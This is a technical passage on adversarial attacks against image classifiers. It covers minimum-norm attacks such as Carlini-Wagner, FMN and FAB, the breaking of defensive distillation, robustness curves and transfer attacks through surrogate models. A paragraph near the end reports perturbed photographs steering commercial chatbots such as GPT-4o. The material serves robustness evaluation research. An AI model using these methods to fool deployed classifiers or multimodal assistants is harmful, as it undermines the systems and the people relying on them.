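DeepFool was still a large improvement in 2015. It usually needed fewer than three steps, and its perturbations were about five times smaller on average than those of FGSM with ε set to fool 90% of images. On two ImageNet classifiers, the ℓ2 norm of DeepFool's perturbations was 0.2% to 0.3% of the image's. The method of Szegedy and colleagues produced slightly larger perturbations and took over 50 seconds per image on one CIFAR-10 network, compared with 1.1 seconds for DeepFool.

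Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network further on FGSM examples and tracked its robustness with both FGSM and DeepFool. DeepFool's better measurements showed a loss of robustness after the first pass through the data. The FGSM measurements did not show this loss and exaggerated the effect of the training.

### The Carlini and Wagner attack

The condition "the label must change" is hard to handle directly, because the label jumps from one class to another and has no useful gradient. Szegedy and colleagues had replaced the condition with a penalty, and Carlini and Wagner kept this idea but changed nearly every detail. For a target class t, their ℓ2 attack solves

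minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · P(x + δ), where P = max(f_k − f_t, −κ)

and f_k is the highest logit among the other classes. With κ = 0, the penalty P is positive while some other class is ahead of t and zero once t has caught up. After that only the size of δ matters. A positive κ makes the attack look for an image that the network assigns to t by a margin of κ.

Carlini and Wagner compared seven penalties on MNIST and found large differences. With randomly chosen target classes, the logit difference above succeeded every time, with an average perturbation of 3.47. Cross-entropy, used in earlier work, also always succeeded but needed a larger average perturbation, 4.35. Three penalties based on probabilities succeeded only 44% to 55% of the time.

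Carlini and Wagner's explanation is that a single constant c has to balance the distance term and the misclassification penalty throughout the search. For one penalty they rejected, the gradient was about 2⁻²⁰ near the original image and 2⁻¹ near the adversarial example, so a value of c large enough to start the search was about half a million times too large by the end. Logits change almost linearly between an image and its adversarial example, so the gradient of a penalty based on them stays roughly constant and one value of c can work throughout.

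In the linear example, the constant c determines how far the search moves toward the boundary. For an untargeted attack the penalty is max(m, 0). Balancing the two terms gives δ = −cw/2, which lowers the margin by c‖w‖₂²/2 = 3c. With c = 0.04 that is 0.12, so the search stops 60% of the way to the boundary and the label doesn't change. The smallest c that reaches the boundary is 2m/‖w‖₂² = 0.067. Any larger value gives the same answer on a linear classifier, but on a network it makes the first steps reduce the penalty without limiting the distance, and the search can end at a needlessly large perturbation.

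The right c depends on the margin and the gradient, so it varies by image. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (Rony, Hafemann and colleagues, 2018) reports best values on MNIST ranging from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵, a factor of about 65,000. The attack therefore runs a binary search over c for each image. It solves the whole problem for one c, lowers c if the label changed or raises it if not, and solves the problem again. In their comparison of penalties, Carlini and Wagner tried 20 values of c per image, with 10,000 steps of the Adam optimiser for each.

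**Keeping pixels valid.** Clipping the image after every step interferes with optimisers such as Adam that carry over information from earlier steps. The attack avoids clipping by writing each pixel as

x_i + δ_i = ½(tanh(u_i) + 1)

and optimising over u. The function tanh always lies between −1 and 1, so every value of u gives a pixel between 0 and 1. This turned out to matter less than the penalty. With the logit difference, clipping after each step gave an average perturbation of 3.41, slightly better than the 3.47 from the change of variables.

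The perturbations are so small that rounding the pixels to whole numbers can undo their effect. When that happens, the attack adjusts one pixel value at a time until the classifier mislabels the image again.

The ℓ∞ norm depends only on the largest entry of δ. If two entries are nearly equal, gradient descent alternates between them, shrinking one while the other grows, and makes no progress. The ℓ∞ version therefore penalises every entry above a threshold τ and lowers τ by 10% whenever all entries are below it. The ℓ0 version runs the ℓ2 attack, finds the pixel whose change contributes least, fixes that pixel at its original value and repeats until the attack fails.

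### The defeat of defensive distillation

The attack became well known for breaking defensive distillation, which was then one of the most promising defences. To use this defence, a developer trains a network with its logits divided by a temperature T, such as 100, before the softmax, then trains a second network with the same architecture and temperature on the first one's output probabilities. The developer deploys the second network without the division. In the original tests on MNIST, the success rate of attacks fell from 91% at T = 1 to 0.5% at T = 100. In July 2016, Papernot and McDaniel reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that the defence also worked against FGSM.

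The defence worked by making gradients vanish. Because the logits are divided by a constant during training, the network learns to produce logits roughly 100 times larger. When the division is removed, the cross-entropy gradient rounds to zero. Multiplying a network's logits by a large constant has the same effect. The same month, Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, shrank the logits again, made two other small changes to a standard attack, and reached the chosen target class on 96.4% of images.

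Their new attacks, published a month later, use logits and so need no such correction. They succeeded on every image under ℓ0, ℓ2 and ℓ∞. Distillation did increase the average ℓ2 size of the perturbations for a random target, from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. Even 0.60 is equivalent to shifting every component of a CIFAR-10 image by less than 3/255. Carlini and Wagner could not explain why FGSM still failed on distilled networks after they rescaled the logits.

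### Adjusting the radius instead of the penalty

The search over c is slow because every new value restarts the optimisation. Rony and colleagues avoided this search with an attack called decoupled direction and norm (DDN). DDN uses a gradient step to set the perturbation's direction, then rescales the perturbation to a chosen ℓ2 length ε. If the current image already fools the classifier, the next ε is 5% smaller, and otherwise it is 5% larger. On MNIST, the average perturbation size after 100 steps of DDN was within 5% of the full Carlini and Wagner attack's, with a small fraction of the computation.

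Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, extended the idea to ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞. Their fast minimum-norm attack (FMN) starts with δ = 0 and repeats four operations:

1. Compute the margin m and its gradient at the current point.
2. Set the radius ε. If no adversarial example has turned up yet, use the linear formula to estimate where the boundary is: ε is the current size of δ plus m/‖∇m‖, with the gradient measured in the same norm as w in the linear case. If the current point is adversarial, record it if it is the closest so far, and shrink ε by a fraction γ or to the size of the closest one, whichever is smaller. If the current point is not adversarial but an earlier one was, enlarge ε by the fraction γ.
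3. Move δ by a step of length α in the direction that lowers m fastest.
4. If δ is larger than ε, project it back to that size, and then clip the pixels.

The table shows six rounds of FMN on the three-pixel classifier under ℓ∞. The step length α is 0.122, then 0.049, then 0.012, and γ stays at 5% to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Round | Radius ε | Perturbation δ | Margin m | Label | Smallest success so far |
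|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0500 | (0.0500, 0.0500, 0.0500) | 0.1000 | right | none |
| 2 | 0.0750 | (0.0700, 0.0100, 0.0700) | −0.0200 | wrong | 0.0700 |
| 3 | 0.0700 | (0.0700, 0.0150, 0.0700) | −0.0100 | wrong | 0.0700 |
| 4 | 0.0665 | (0.0665, 0.0050, 0.0665) | −0.0045 | wrong | 0.0665 |
| 5 | 0.0632 | (0.0632, 0.0100, 0.0632) | 0.0005 | right | 0.0665 |
| 6 | 0.0663 | (0.0663, 0.0150, 0.0663) | −0.0027 | wrong | 0.0663 |

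The first two radii are the ones DeepFool would use. DeepFool would stop at its first success, but FMN keeps tightening the radius and has already found a smaller perturbation than DeepFool's 0.0765. The true minimum is 0.0625, so an adversarial example exists at round 5's radius of 0.0632, but the round narrowly misses it because the second pixel is slightly off. With γ fixed at 5%, the radius would keep jumping back and forth across the boundary, so the real attack shrinks both γ and α smoothly over the run to let the search settle.

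In round 2, the radius is 0.075 but the perturbation reaches only 0.070. FMN leaves it there, whereas DDN would stretch it to the full radius. Pintor and colleagues argue that this stretching hinders the search under other norms, especially those that favour changing few pixels. FMN also follows the logit margin, while DDN follows cross-entropy. A later variant, *HO-FMN* (2024), starts with an infinite radius so that the search is unrestricted at first, and also tunes the attack's settings.

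### Following the boundary and balancing the penalty

The fast adaptive boundary attack (FAB), described in Croce and Hein's *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019), corrects DeepFool's main weakness by drawing the search towards the original image. It uses the same linear approximation of the boundary as DeepFool, but finds both the point on it nearest the current image and the point nearest the original. The next image is a weighted average of these two points. The weight on the point nearest the original is small (Croce and Hein cap it at 0.1 in one experiment), because the approximation comes from the current image and may be wrong near the original.

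After each success, FAB moves the image 10% of the way back to the original and continues from there. It ends with a short search along the line between the original and the closest adversarial example. FAB accounts for the pixel limits when it computes the nearest point, whereas DeepFool ignores them and clips afterwards. It has no step size to tune. Like the DLR loss, it is unaffected in exact arithmetic by rescaling the logits, so the large logits that defensive distillation produces don't hinder it. FAB is one of the four attacks in AutoAttack.

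Matyasko and Chau (2021), in *PDPGD*, keep the penalty but adjust its weight during a single run. They describe the search as a game between two players. One player changes the perturbation to reduce a weighted sum of its size and the penalty, and the other raises the penalty's weight when the classifier's label is still correct. Both move at every step, so the attack doesn't have to finish one optimisation before trying another weight.

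The full name, primal-dual proximal gradient descent, refers to how the attack handles norms that lack a usable gradient. The attack takes a gradient step on the penalty alone, then a proximal step, which finds the best trade-off between staying close to the new point and having a small norm. For ℓ1, the proximal step moves every entry of δ towards zero by the same amount and sets the smallest entries to exactly zero. For ℓ0, it sets small entries to zero and leaves large ones unchanged.

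The ℓ0 norm is the hardest case. An entry counts as one change whether it is 0.001 or 0.9, so making it slightly smaller doesn't alter the count, and the gradient is zero wherever it exists. An attack can replace the count with a smooth approximation such as δ_i²/(δ_i² + 0.001), which is about 0.99 for an entry of 0.3 and about 0.09 for an entry of 0.01. Its gradient pushes small entries towards zero. The attack in *σ-zero* (2024) uses a differentiable approximation of this kind, together with a projection that removes small changes. The projection adapts during the run to balance fooling the classifier against changing few entries. FMN uses a simpler rule for ℓ0, keeping the ε largest entries of δ and setting the rest to zero.

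### A minimum-norm version of APGD

In 2026 Scionis and colleagues adapted Auto-PGD (APGD) to the minimum-norm problem. APGD was already among the strongest attacks under ℓ1 and ℓ∞, but it needs a fixed ε. Their version, APGD_min, gives each image its own radius and changes it during the run, much as FMN does. It sets the first radius with the linear formula. After a success the radius shrinks towards the size of the best perturbation found, and after a failure it grows, by amounts that decrease over the run.

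APGD_min makes two other changes to APGD. When the radius changes, it scales the step size by the same factor, because a step that suits a large radius would overshoot at a small one. At the checkpoints where it halves the step, it returns to the best adversarial example found so far instead of the point with the highest loss.

### From distances to a robustness curve

For each image, all these attacks return the size of the smallest label-changing perturbation they found, and these sizes are enough to draw a whole robustness curve. Suppose we run two attacks, A and B, on the same five images under ℓ∞. The sizes below are in units of 1/255, and the last column gives the true minimum, which is normally unknown.

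| Image | Attack A | Attack B | Smaller of the two | True minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (already misclassified) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 9 | 10 | 9 | 7 |
| 5 | 14 | 14 | 14 | 13 |

Robust accuracy at ε is the share of images with a distance larger than ε. Attack A's curve starts at a clean accuracy of 80% and drops to 60% at 2/255, 40% at 5/255, 20% at 9/255 and zero at 14/255. Finding robust accuracy at another ε only requires counting the images again. Rony and colleagues used this method on an ordinary MNIST network under ℓ2 and found a robust accuracy of 40.8% at ε = 1.5 and 9.2% at ε = 2.0.

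The search may miss a smaller perturbation, so each distance is an upper bound on the true minimum, and the measured curve lies on or above the true one. In the example, attack A gives a robust accuracy of 40% at 8/255, but the true value is 20% because the attack missed a small enough perturbation for image 4.

Taking the smaller distance for each image gives a curve that is never higher than either attack's curve. At 4/255 this lowers attack A's figure from 60% to the correct 40%, but at 8/255 it changes nothing, because both attacks missed the same perturbation. Cinà and colleagues apply this rule to all the attacks in AttackBench to get their best estimate of each image's minimum distance.

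The gaps between attacks can be large in practice. These are the robust accuracies that Rony and colleagues measured on two MNIST networks at an ℓ2 budget of 1.5:

| Attack | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network (Mądry and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 81.8% | 93.1% |
| Carlini and Wagner | 42.1% | 73.0% |
| DDN | 45.2% | 69.9% |
| Smallest distance from the three | 40.8% | 67.3% |

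DeepFool alone would have made the ordinary network look twice as robust as it was. The Carlini and Wagner attack did better than DDN on one network and worse on the other. On both networks, combining all three attacks gave a lower estimate of robustness than any one alone.

A fixed-budget attack can also produce a curve, but it needs a separate run for every ε. To compare AutoAttack with their own method, Scionis and colleagues ran AutoAttack at ten budgets for each model and joined the results with straight lines. A single run is a poor guide to the smallest perturbation, because a search that maximises the loss tends to use its whole budget. In the hand-worked PGD example where the third pixel started at 0.97, the attack returned a perturbation of size 0.10, although anything slightly above 0.04 would have changed the label. Finding each image's distance by repeated halving also takes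 several runs, with four needed to narrow a range of 16/255 to 1/255.

A fixed-budget attack is not reliably stronger than a minimum-norm attack at the evaluator's chosen ε, even though it uses all its computation there. Pintor and colleagues gave FMN and PGD 1,000 steps' worth of computation each on two ImageNet networks and compared them at fixed budgets under three norms. FMN fooled more images in five of the six comparisons, by 4 to 9 percentage points, and tied in the sixth. AutoAttack is stronger than plain PGD. Compared with AutoAttack, the largest combination of minimum-norm attacks that Scionis and colleagues built gave a robust accuracy 1.5 points lower on average under ℓ2 at the standard budgets, but 0.2 points higher under ℓ∞.

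## How can a surrogate model stand in for a hidden target?

The searches described so far need the target's gradients. An attacker without access to the target's weights can run them on a surrogate, a model whose weights the attacker has, and submit the altered image to the target. This relies on transferability, which means that an image altered to fool one classifier often fools another, even one with a different architecture.

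In the simplest form of the attack, the attacker downloads a public network that does the same task as the target, or trains one on similar data, and runs PGD or a similar attack on this surrogate. The attacker contacts the target only once, to submit the finished image, so limiting the number of requests is no defence. For this reason, Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, consider transfer attacks the most realistic threat to deployed classifiers. An attacker who can query the target may also train the surrogate on its outputs.

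### Why do adversarial examples transfer?

Let g be the gradient of the target's loss at the original image, and s the gradient of the surrogate's. Under the ℓ2 norm, the attacker moves the image a distance ε along s. The linear approximation predicts that this raises the target's loss by

ε‖g‖₂ · cos(s, g),

where cos(s, g) is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. An attacker with full access would gain ε‖g‖₂, so the cosine is the fraction of that gain that survives the transfer. Even a small cosine is useful. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 components, and two random directions in a space that large typically have a cosine of about 0.003 in absolute value. A surrogate with a cosine of 0.1 gives only a tenth of the white-box gain, but that is nearly 40 times what a random direction would give.

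The three-pixel linear classifier used earlier, with margin 2.5 − 2x₁ − x₂ − x₃, can serve as a surrogate. Suppose the hidden target has the margin 1.35 − 2x₁ − 1.5x₂ + 0.5x₃. Both margins are 0.20 at the image (0.50, 0.40, 0.90), but raising the third pixel lowers the surrogate's margin and raises the target's. The smallest ℓ∞ perturbation that reaches the surrogate's boundary adds 0.05 to every pixel. This leaves the target with a margin of 0.05, so its label is still correct. Adding 0.10 to every pixel lowers the target's margin to −0.10 and changes the label. An attacker who knew the target would have lowered the third pixel by 0.10 instead, reducing the margin by 0.40 rather than 0.30.

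A minimum-norm perturbation is a poor choice for transfer because it stops just past the surrogate's decision boundary, and the target's boundary may be slightly further away. For this reason, *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) uses attacks that make the largest perturbation allowed.

Using the linear approximation, Demontis and colleagues derive three influences on how well an attack transfers: the size of the target's input gradients, their alignment with the surrogate's, and the variance of the surrogate's loss, meaning how much it would change with different training data. A surrogate with high variance has an irregular loss surface, and the search can end at a local maximum that other models do not share. Experiments on handwritten digits, faces and Android malware supported all three. Attacks from simpler surrogates usually transferred better,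 because those surrogates' losses varied less.

Alignment does not explain why separately trained models should have similar gradients in the first place. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, propose that the models learn the same fragile patterns from the data. They define a feature as any function φ(x) that turns an image into a number. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is

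- useful if the average of y · φ(x) is above zero, so that it helps predict the label;
- robustly useful if the average of the smallest value of y · φ(x + δ), over all allowed δ, is also above zero.

A useful, non-robust feature predicts the label on ordinary images, but a small perturbation can reverse its correlation with the label. Ordinary training doesn't distinguish these features from robust ones, so classifiers use both. If two classifiers have learned the same non-robust features, a perturbation that reverses those features will affect both classifiers.

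To test whether such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues picked a random class t for each training image, added a small perturbation that made a standard network label the image t, and stored the altered image with t as its label. To a person, the altered images look mislabelled, with dogs marked as trucks, for example. A new network trained only on these images still classified unaltered test images with good accuracy. The visible content of the training images did not predict their labels, so the new network must have learned from the perturbations, and the patterns it learned must also occur in real photographs. Architectures that learned more from the altered images were also easier to fool with transferred attacks.

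This is strong evidence that some perturbations contain real, shared features, but not that all of them do. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Nakkiran had built adversarial examples that do not use non-robust features, and that a network cannot learn to classify real images from these examples.

*The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) measured how far each model's decision boundary was from a real image in a given direction. On average, the boundaries of two models were closer to each other than to the image, so a perturbation that crosses one boundary has a good chance of crossing the other. For two networks trained on MNIST digits, the adversarial examples that transferred filled a space of about 25 dimensions. The paper also presented a variant of MNIST on which adversarial examples did not transfer between a linear and a quadratic model, so transfer, though common,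 is not inevitable even between models trained on the same data.

The three explanations are compatible. Models that rely on the same features tend to put their boundaries in similar places, and near a boundary the gradient of the margin is perpendicular to it. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) summarises earlier work similarly, attributing failed transfer to a mismatch in the models' internal geometry.

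*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) varied how networks arrange their features and measured how often attacks transferred between networks trained from different random seeds. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the directions that stand for different features overlap, and a change in one disturbs others. The best attack directions depend only on the angles between features, so they are the same for two networks whose feature directions differ only by a rotation or reflection. When correlations in the training data gave the networks similar arrangements of features, 98% of attacks transferred, compared with 33% when the arrangements were partly similar and 5% when the data was uncorrelated.

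### Overfitting to the surrogate

An attack that works perfectly on the surrogate can still transfer badly. In February 2026 Wang and colleagues published a benchmark that measures transfer under uniform conditions. For most of the untargeted attacks, it used ResNet-50 as the surrogate, 1,000 ImageNet-style photographs, an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255 and ten steps. It tested the resulting images on 13 models: four convolutional networks including ResNet-50 itself, four vision transformers, and five defended systems. A convolutional network slides small filters across the image, while a vision transformer divides the image into patches and learns which patches to combine.

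The ten-step I-FGSM attack fooled the surrogate, ResNet-50, on 99.6% of images but the standard vision transformer, ViT, on only 7.5%. A single FGSM step was far weaker on ResNet-50 but did better on all twelve other models.

This resembles overfitting, where a model learns peculiarities of its training data that do not hold elsewhere. Each new gradient lets the search exploit finer details of the surrogate's loss surface, many of which other models do not share. Most remedies therefore smooth or vary the gradient so that the search follows only the gradient's more stable parts.

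**Momentum.** MI-FGSM keeps a running total v of past gradients and takes the sign of the total. With g now standing for the surrogate's gradient at the current image x′, each step is

v ← μ · v + g / ‖g‖₁, then x′ ← x′ + α · sign(v),

followed by the usual clipping. Dividing by ‖g‖₁ gives every gradient the same weight when it enters the total, and the constant μ sets how quickly old gradients fade. A direction that appears in several steps accumulates, while one that keeps reversing cancels out.

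**Averaging over nearby points.** Variance tuning (VMI-FGSM) replaces g with the average gradient at random points near x′. Features of the surrogate's loss only a few pixel levels wide have little effect on this average. Later attacks choose the points differently, for example by sampling along the previous step's direction.

**Flat maxima.** If the target's loss surface is a slightly shifted version of the surrogate's, an image on a narrow peak may lose most of its effect, but one on a broad plateau will not. Reverse adversarial perturbation (RAP) therefore looks for an image whose loss stays high even after the worst small change r:

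maximise over δ the minimum of L(x + δ + r, y) over all r with ‖r‖∞ ≤ ρ.

Other attacks subtract from the loss a penalty for large gradients, since the gradient is small on a plateau. The best gradient-based attack in the benchmark, MEF, combines a max–min search with averaging over neighbours.

**Transformed inputs.** The attacker can also average the gradient over N altered copies of the image,

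g = (1/N) · [∇ₓL(T₁(x′), y) + … + ∇ₓL(T_N(x′), y)],

where each T is a random transformation such as resizing, shifting or rescaling. The perturbation then has to work on all the copies, which discourages it from relying on exact pixel positions. Some of the more successful versions transform parts of the image separately. One divides it into blocks, then shuffles and rotates them. The strongest attack in the benchmark, OPS, combines many transformations with random perturbations.

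**Feature-level losses.** Middle layers respond to parts and textures that other networks also detect, while final layers are more specific to the model. The feature importance-aware attack (FIA) lowers a weighted sum of a middle layer's activations, w₁F₁(x′) + w₂F₂(x′) + …. Each weight is the gradient of the correct class's score with respect to that activation, averaged over randomly masked copies of the image, so activations that matter to the correct class in many copies count most.

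The attacker can also train a second network, a generator G, to produce perturbed images. Training adjusts G's weights to maximise the average of L(clip(G(x)), y) on the surrogate, where the clip keeps G's output within the budget. Some versions use a feature-level loss instead. After training, each new image needs only one pass through G rather than a separate search. The best generator in the benchmark, LTP, fooled the 13 models on 75.1% of images on average.

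The table shows how often representative attacks fooled the surrogate, ViT and all 13 models.

| Attack | Main idea | ResNet-50 (surrogate) | ViT | Average of 13 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | one full-sized step | 49.2% | 11.9% | 30.3% |
| I-FGSM | ten small steps | 99.6% | 7.5% | 27.7% |
| MI-FGSM | momentum | 99.9% | 14.5% | 38.3% |
| FIA | weighted middle-layer features | 98.0% | 12.6% | 38.6% |
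| DIM | random resizing and padding | 98.7% | 27.5% | 49.6% |
| VMI-FGSM | averaging over neighbours | 99.6% | 31.9% | 52.7% |
| BFA | refined feature weights | 98.4% | 52.7% | 71.6% |
| MEF | flat maxima | 99.3% | 68.4% | 77.5% |
| OPS | combined transformations | 99.8% | 90.6% | 91.2% |

The averages include the surrogate, which inflates them more for the weaker attacks. Without it, I-FGSM's average falls from 27.7% to 21.7%, while OPS's falls only from 91.2% to 90.4%.

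Success rates against defended models are harder to interpret because the benchmark reports the share of altered images that a model labels wrongly, including those it would have mislabeled without the attack. The adversarially trained model mislabeled 39.7% of images under I-FGSM and 40.6% under MI-FGSM. Since MI-FGSM is the stronger attack but barely raised the rate, most of these errors were probably ones the model would have made anyway. OPS raised the rate to 60.9%.

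### Weak baselines and a generous budget

Wang and colleagues also found that many papers had compared their attacks with weak ones. VMI-FGSM, an early improvement on momentum, averaged 52.7%. Ten of the 21 gradient-based attacks listed after it scored lower, two of them at 31.4% and 36.3%. Several attacks that transform the input did no better than an earlier one that averages over differently resized copies of the image, and some of their papers had compared them only with gradient-based attacks, which tend to be weaker.

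The benchmark fixes the number of steps but not the number of gradients computed in each. An attack that averages over twenty neighbours computes far more gradients in ten steps than one that uses a single gradient per step, so some of the low-scoring attacks may compare better when all attacks use the same amount of computation. Wang and colleagues recommend reporting computation in future papers. They also recommend saving adversarial examples as ordinary image files before testing, because an attacker usually has to submit a file with whole-number pixel values.

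In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue that a perturbation of 16/255 can damage an image enough to confuse many models, even if the models share no particular weakness. They tested attacks from a ResNet-50 surrogate on three newer networks, using 500 images that every model classified correctly before the attack. OPS fooled the three targets on 71.9% of images at 16/255 but only 14.3% at 4/255. MEF fell from 49.4% to 8.6%, and plain PGD from 6.2% to 2.8%. At 4/255, all three attacks still fooled the surrogate at least 96% of the time.

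This shows that the usual success rates depend heavily on the budget, but general damage to the image is not the only possible reason. With the same 16/255 budget, PGD fooled the targets on only 6.2% of images, so the form of the perturbation matters as well as its size. The gradient calculation also predicts a drop in success at smaller budgets. When the surrogate's gradient is only weakly aligned with the target's, the attacker needs a much larger step to have the same effect as a white-box attack. The higher figures are the relevant ones for a system where changes of 16/255 would go unnoticed.

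### Transfer to a chosen label

A targeted attack on an ImageNet classifier has to make one particular class score higher than the other 999, and the attacker cannot see the model's decision boundaries. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) describes untargeted transfer as easy because the attack only has to push the target model's features in unrelated directions. It cites success rates for a momentum attack of up to 87.9% when untargeted, but at most about 20% when targeted.

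The 2026 benchmark gave targeted attacks 300 steps instead of ten, and most still transferred poorly. One method designed for targeted attacks reached the chosen label on 100% of images on ResNet-50 but only 0.9% on ViT. Wang and colleagues describe Everywhere Attack as the state of the art. It perturbs many local regions of the image so that whichever regions the target model relies on contain evidence for the chosen class. Its success rate averaged 41.3% across the 13 models. In the same results, L2T averaged 56.6%, although it is an untargeted method that they included only for reference. L2T learns which image transformations to combine as it runs.

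Defences were much harder to fool in this way. L2T made the adversarially trained model output the chosen label for 0.2% of images. OPS had a lower overall average success rate, 37.7%, but succeeded on 45.2% of images against that model.

Targeted transfer is a demanding test of the idea that models share non-robust features. If a perturbation aimed at "cat" consists of cat features that every network uses, other networks should also classify the image as a cat. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, plain PGD with a budget of 16/255 almost always produced the chosen label on the surrogate but never on the three targets. This suggests that most of what an ordinary attack adds is specific to the surrogate. The result is consistent with the relabelling experiment, because a network trained on many thousands of perturbed images can learn a faint pattern that they share,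 even if the pattern is too weak in any one image to change another network's prediction.

*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that non-robust features are entangled with robust ones, which people can recognise, and uses this relationship to make targeted examples that transfer well. The paper implies that an attacker should look for perturbations that contain recognisable features of the chosen class. One way to find them is to attack many surrogates at once.

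### How many surrogates?

With T surrogates, the attacker usually averages their losses. For a chosen label t, the problem becomes

minimise (1/T) · [L₁(x + δ, t) + … + L_T(x + δ, t)], subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

A perturbation that exploits a peculiarity of one surrogate lowers only one term, so the search favours weaknesses that the surrogates have in common.

In the 2026 benchmark, a momentum attack on an ensemble of four convolutional networks fooled ViT on 32.2% of images, compared with 14.5% for the same attack on ResNet-50 alone. Across the nine models outside the ensemble, the average success rate rose from 27.7% to 52.2%. OPS averaged 87.7% on the same nine models with one surrogate, so a better search can improve transfer more than three extra surrogates do. The extra surrogates did little for targeted transfer with the momentum attack, which reached the chosen label on fewer than 1%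 of images for each of the nine models even when it used all four networks.

An attack does not have to use every surrogate at every step. *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* (2025) compared fixed and changing ensembles on eight targets. Using all four surrogates at every step gave an average success rate of 45.2%, and using the same three throughout gave 40.6%. Selecting three of the four anew at each step also gave 45.2%, with about 28% less memory than the full ensemble, and selecting two gave 44.4%. The variety of surrogates used over the whole run seems to matter more than the number used at each step.

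Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, went up to 64 surrogates. They ran targeted attacks with a budget of 8/255 on 100 images and tested them on seven other networks. The success rate followed

success rate = α · log T + C,

so each doubling of the number of surrogates added about the same number of percentage points. The slope α depended on the target's architecture, and C on the settings and the chosen label. The formula cannot hold indefinitely, because a success rate cannot exceed 100%. In their untargeted tests, Liu and colleagues had to reduce the budget to 2/255 to keep the success rate from levelling off too early. With few surrogates the results also varied widely, depending on which ones the attacker happened to pick.

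Simple averaging works poorly in large ensembles. The gradients of ordinary networks point in very different directions, and as the number of networks grew, the averaged gradient shrank towards zero and the momentum attack made little progress. Liu and colleagues therefore used the common weakness attack (CWA), which promotes alignment between the surrogates' gradients and searches for flat regions. But CWA did worse than simple averaging in the benchmark's untargeted test with four surrogates, where its average success rate on the nine unseen models was 43.2%, nine points lower.

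As the ensemble grew, the perturbations began to look like the chosen object. This fits the idea that attacking many models at once isolates the features they share. But a perturbation that adds a faint but visible bird to a photograph may also change the photograph's true label, as with the handwritten 3 that came to look partly like a 7.

Liu and colleagues also attacked commercial chatbots, whose internals were hidden. They altered photographs using 12 public image encoders as surrogates, then asked the chatbots to describe the results. With a perturbation limit of 8/255, GPT-4o, then a leading model, mentioned the object the attack targeted in 22% to 58% of cases, depending on the object. At 16/255 the range was 52% to 99%. The chatbots tested are now outdated, but the experiment shows that attacks can transfer without knowledge of the target's architecture or training data.

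### Is a robust model a better surrogate?

The choice of surrogate can matter as much as the choice of attack. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, plain PGD using an ordinary ResNet-50 as the surrogate fooled three other networks on 6.2% of images at 16/255. The same attack using an adversarially trained transformer fooled four ordinary networks on 78.5%. A newer ordinary surrogate also helped OPS, which fooled ViT-B on 65.0% of images with ResNet-50 and on 92.8% with ConvNeXt-B. Demontis and colleagues' finding that simple surrogates work better on small tasks may therefore not extend to large photograph classifiers.

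Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, tested how adversarial training affects transfer. They trained 36 architectures adversarially and compared them with ordinary versions of the same architectures. For the transfer tests they used four small architectures as surrogates and eight larger ones as targets, each in both versions. The attack combined momentum with integrated gradients, which average the gradient over copies of the image from black to full brightness. Attacks made on adversarially trained surrogates transferred better to both ordinary and adversarially trained targets.

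Fenaux and colleagues ran nine attacks on 181 models and found that defended surrogates, taken from RobustBench, worked better against defended targets, while ordinary surrogates worked much better against ordinary targets. The table gives the share of images that the targets misclassified in each study. The figures for Fenaux and colleagues are averages over the nine attacks, using the defended surrogate of median robustness.

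| Surrogate and target | Awad and colleagues, ImageNet, 16/255 | Fenaux and colleagues, ImageNet, 4/255 | Fenaux and colleagues, CIFAR-10, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary surrogate, ordinary target | 67.1% | 57.4% | 77.4% |
| Defended surrogate, ordinary target | 73.4% | 32.4% | 26.8% |
| Ordinary surrogate, defended target | 51.9% | 30.0% | 14.8% |
| Defended surrogate, defended target | 86.8% | 32.6% | 21.3% |

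The error rates include images that the targets misclassify without any attack. In the study by Fenaux and colleagues, defended targets misclassified 28.3% of ImageNet images without an attack, so attacks from ordinary surrogates added less than two points to their error rate. Switching to a defended surrogate increased the error rate only slightly on average, but much more for some attacks. On CIFAR-10, the best attack added 3.4 points to the defended targets' error rate with ordinary surrogates and 17.2 points with a defended one.

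In both studies, then, a defended surrogate works better against a defended target. Their results differ for ordinary targets, and several differences in design could explain this. Awad and colleagues used four times the ImageNet budget. A perturbation from a robust model has to alter patterns that survive small changes, which may require a larger perturbation than 4/255 allows. Awad and colleagues' adversarial training was also mild, with a budget of only 2/255, and one of their networks, DenseNet121, kept just 13.3% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack at 4/255. Such networks may have lost their most fragile features while still having much in common with ordinary ones. Neither study varied the budget and the strength of the training separately, so it is unclear which matters more.

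LGV, one of the nine attacks, continues to train the surrogate at a high learning rate and attacks the resulting versions of it. On CIFAR-10, LGV with the most robust surrogate made ordinary targets misclassify 95.5% of images, while none of the other eight attacks exceeded 33% with that surrogate. Fenaux and colleagues suspect that the extra training removes some of the surrogate's robustness. If so, strong robustness makes a surrogate unsuitable for ordinary targets, but a mildly robust one could still work well.

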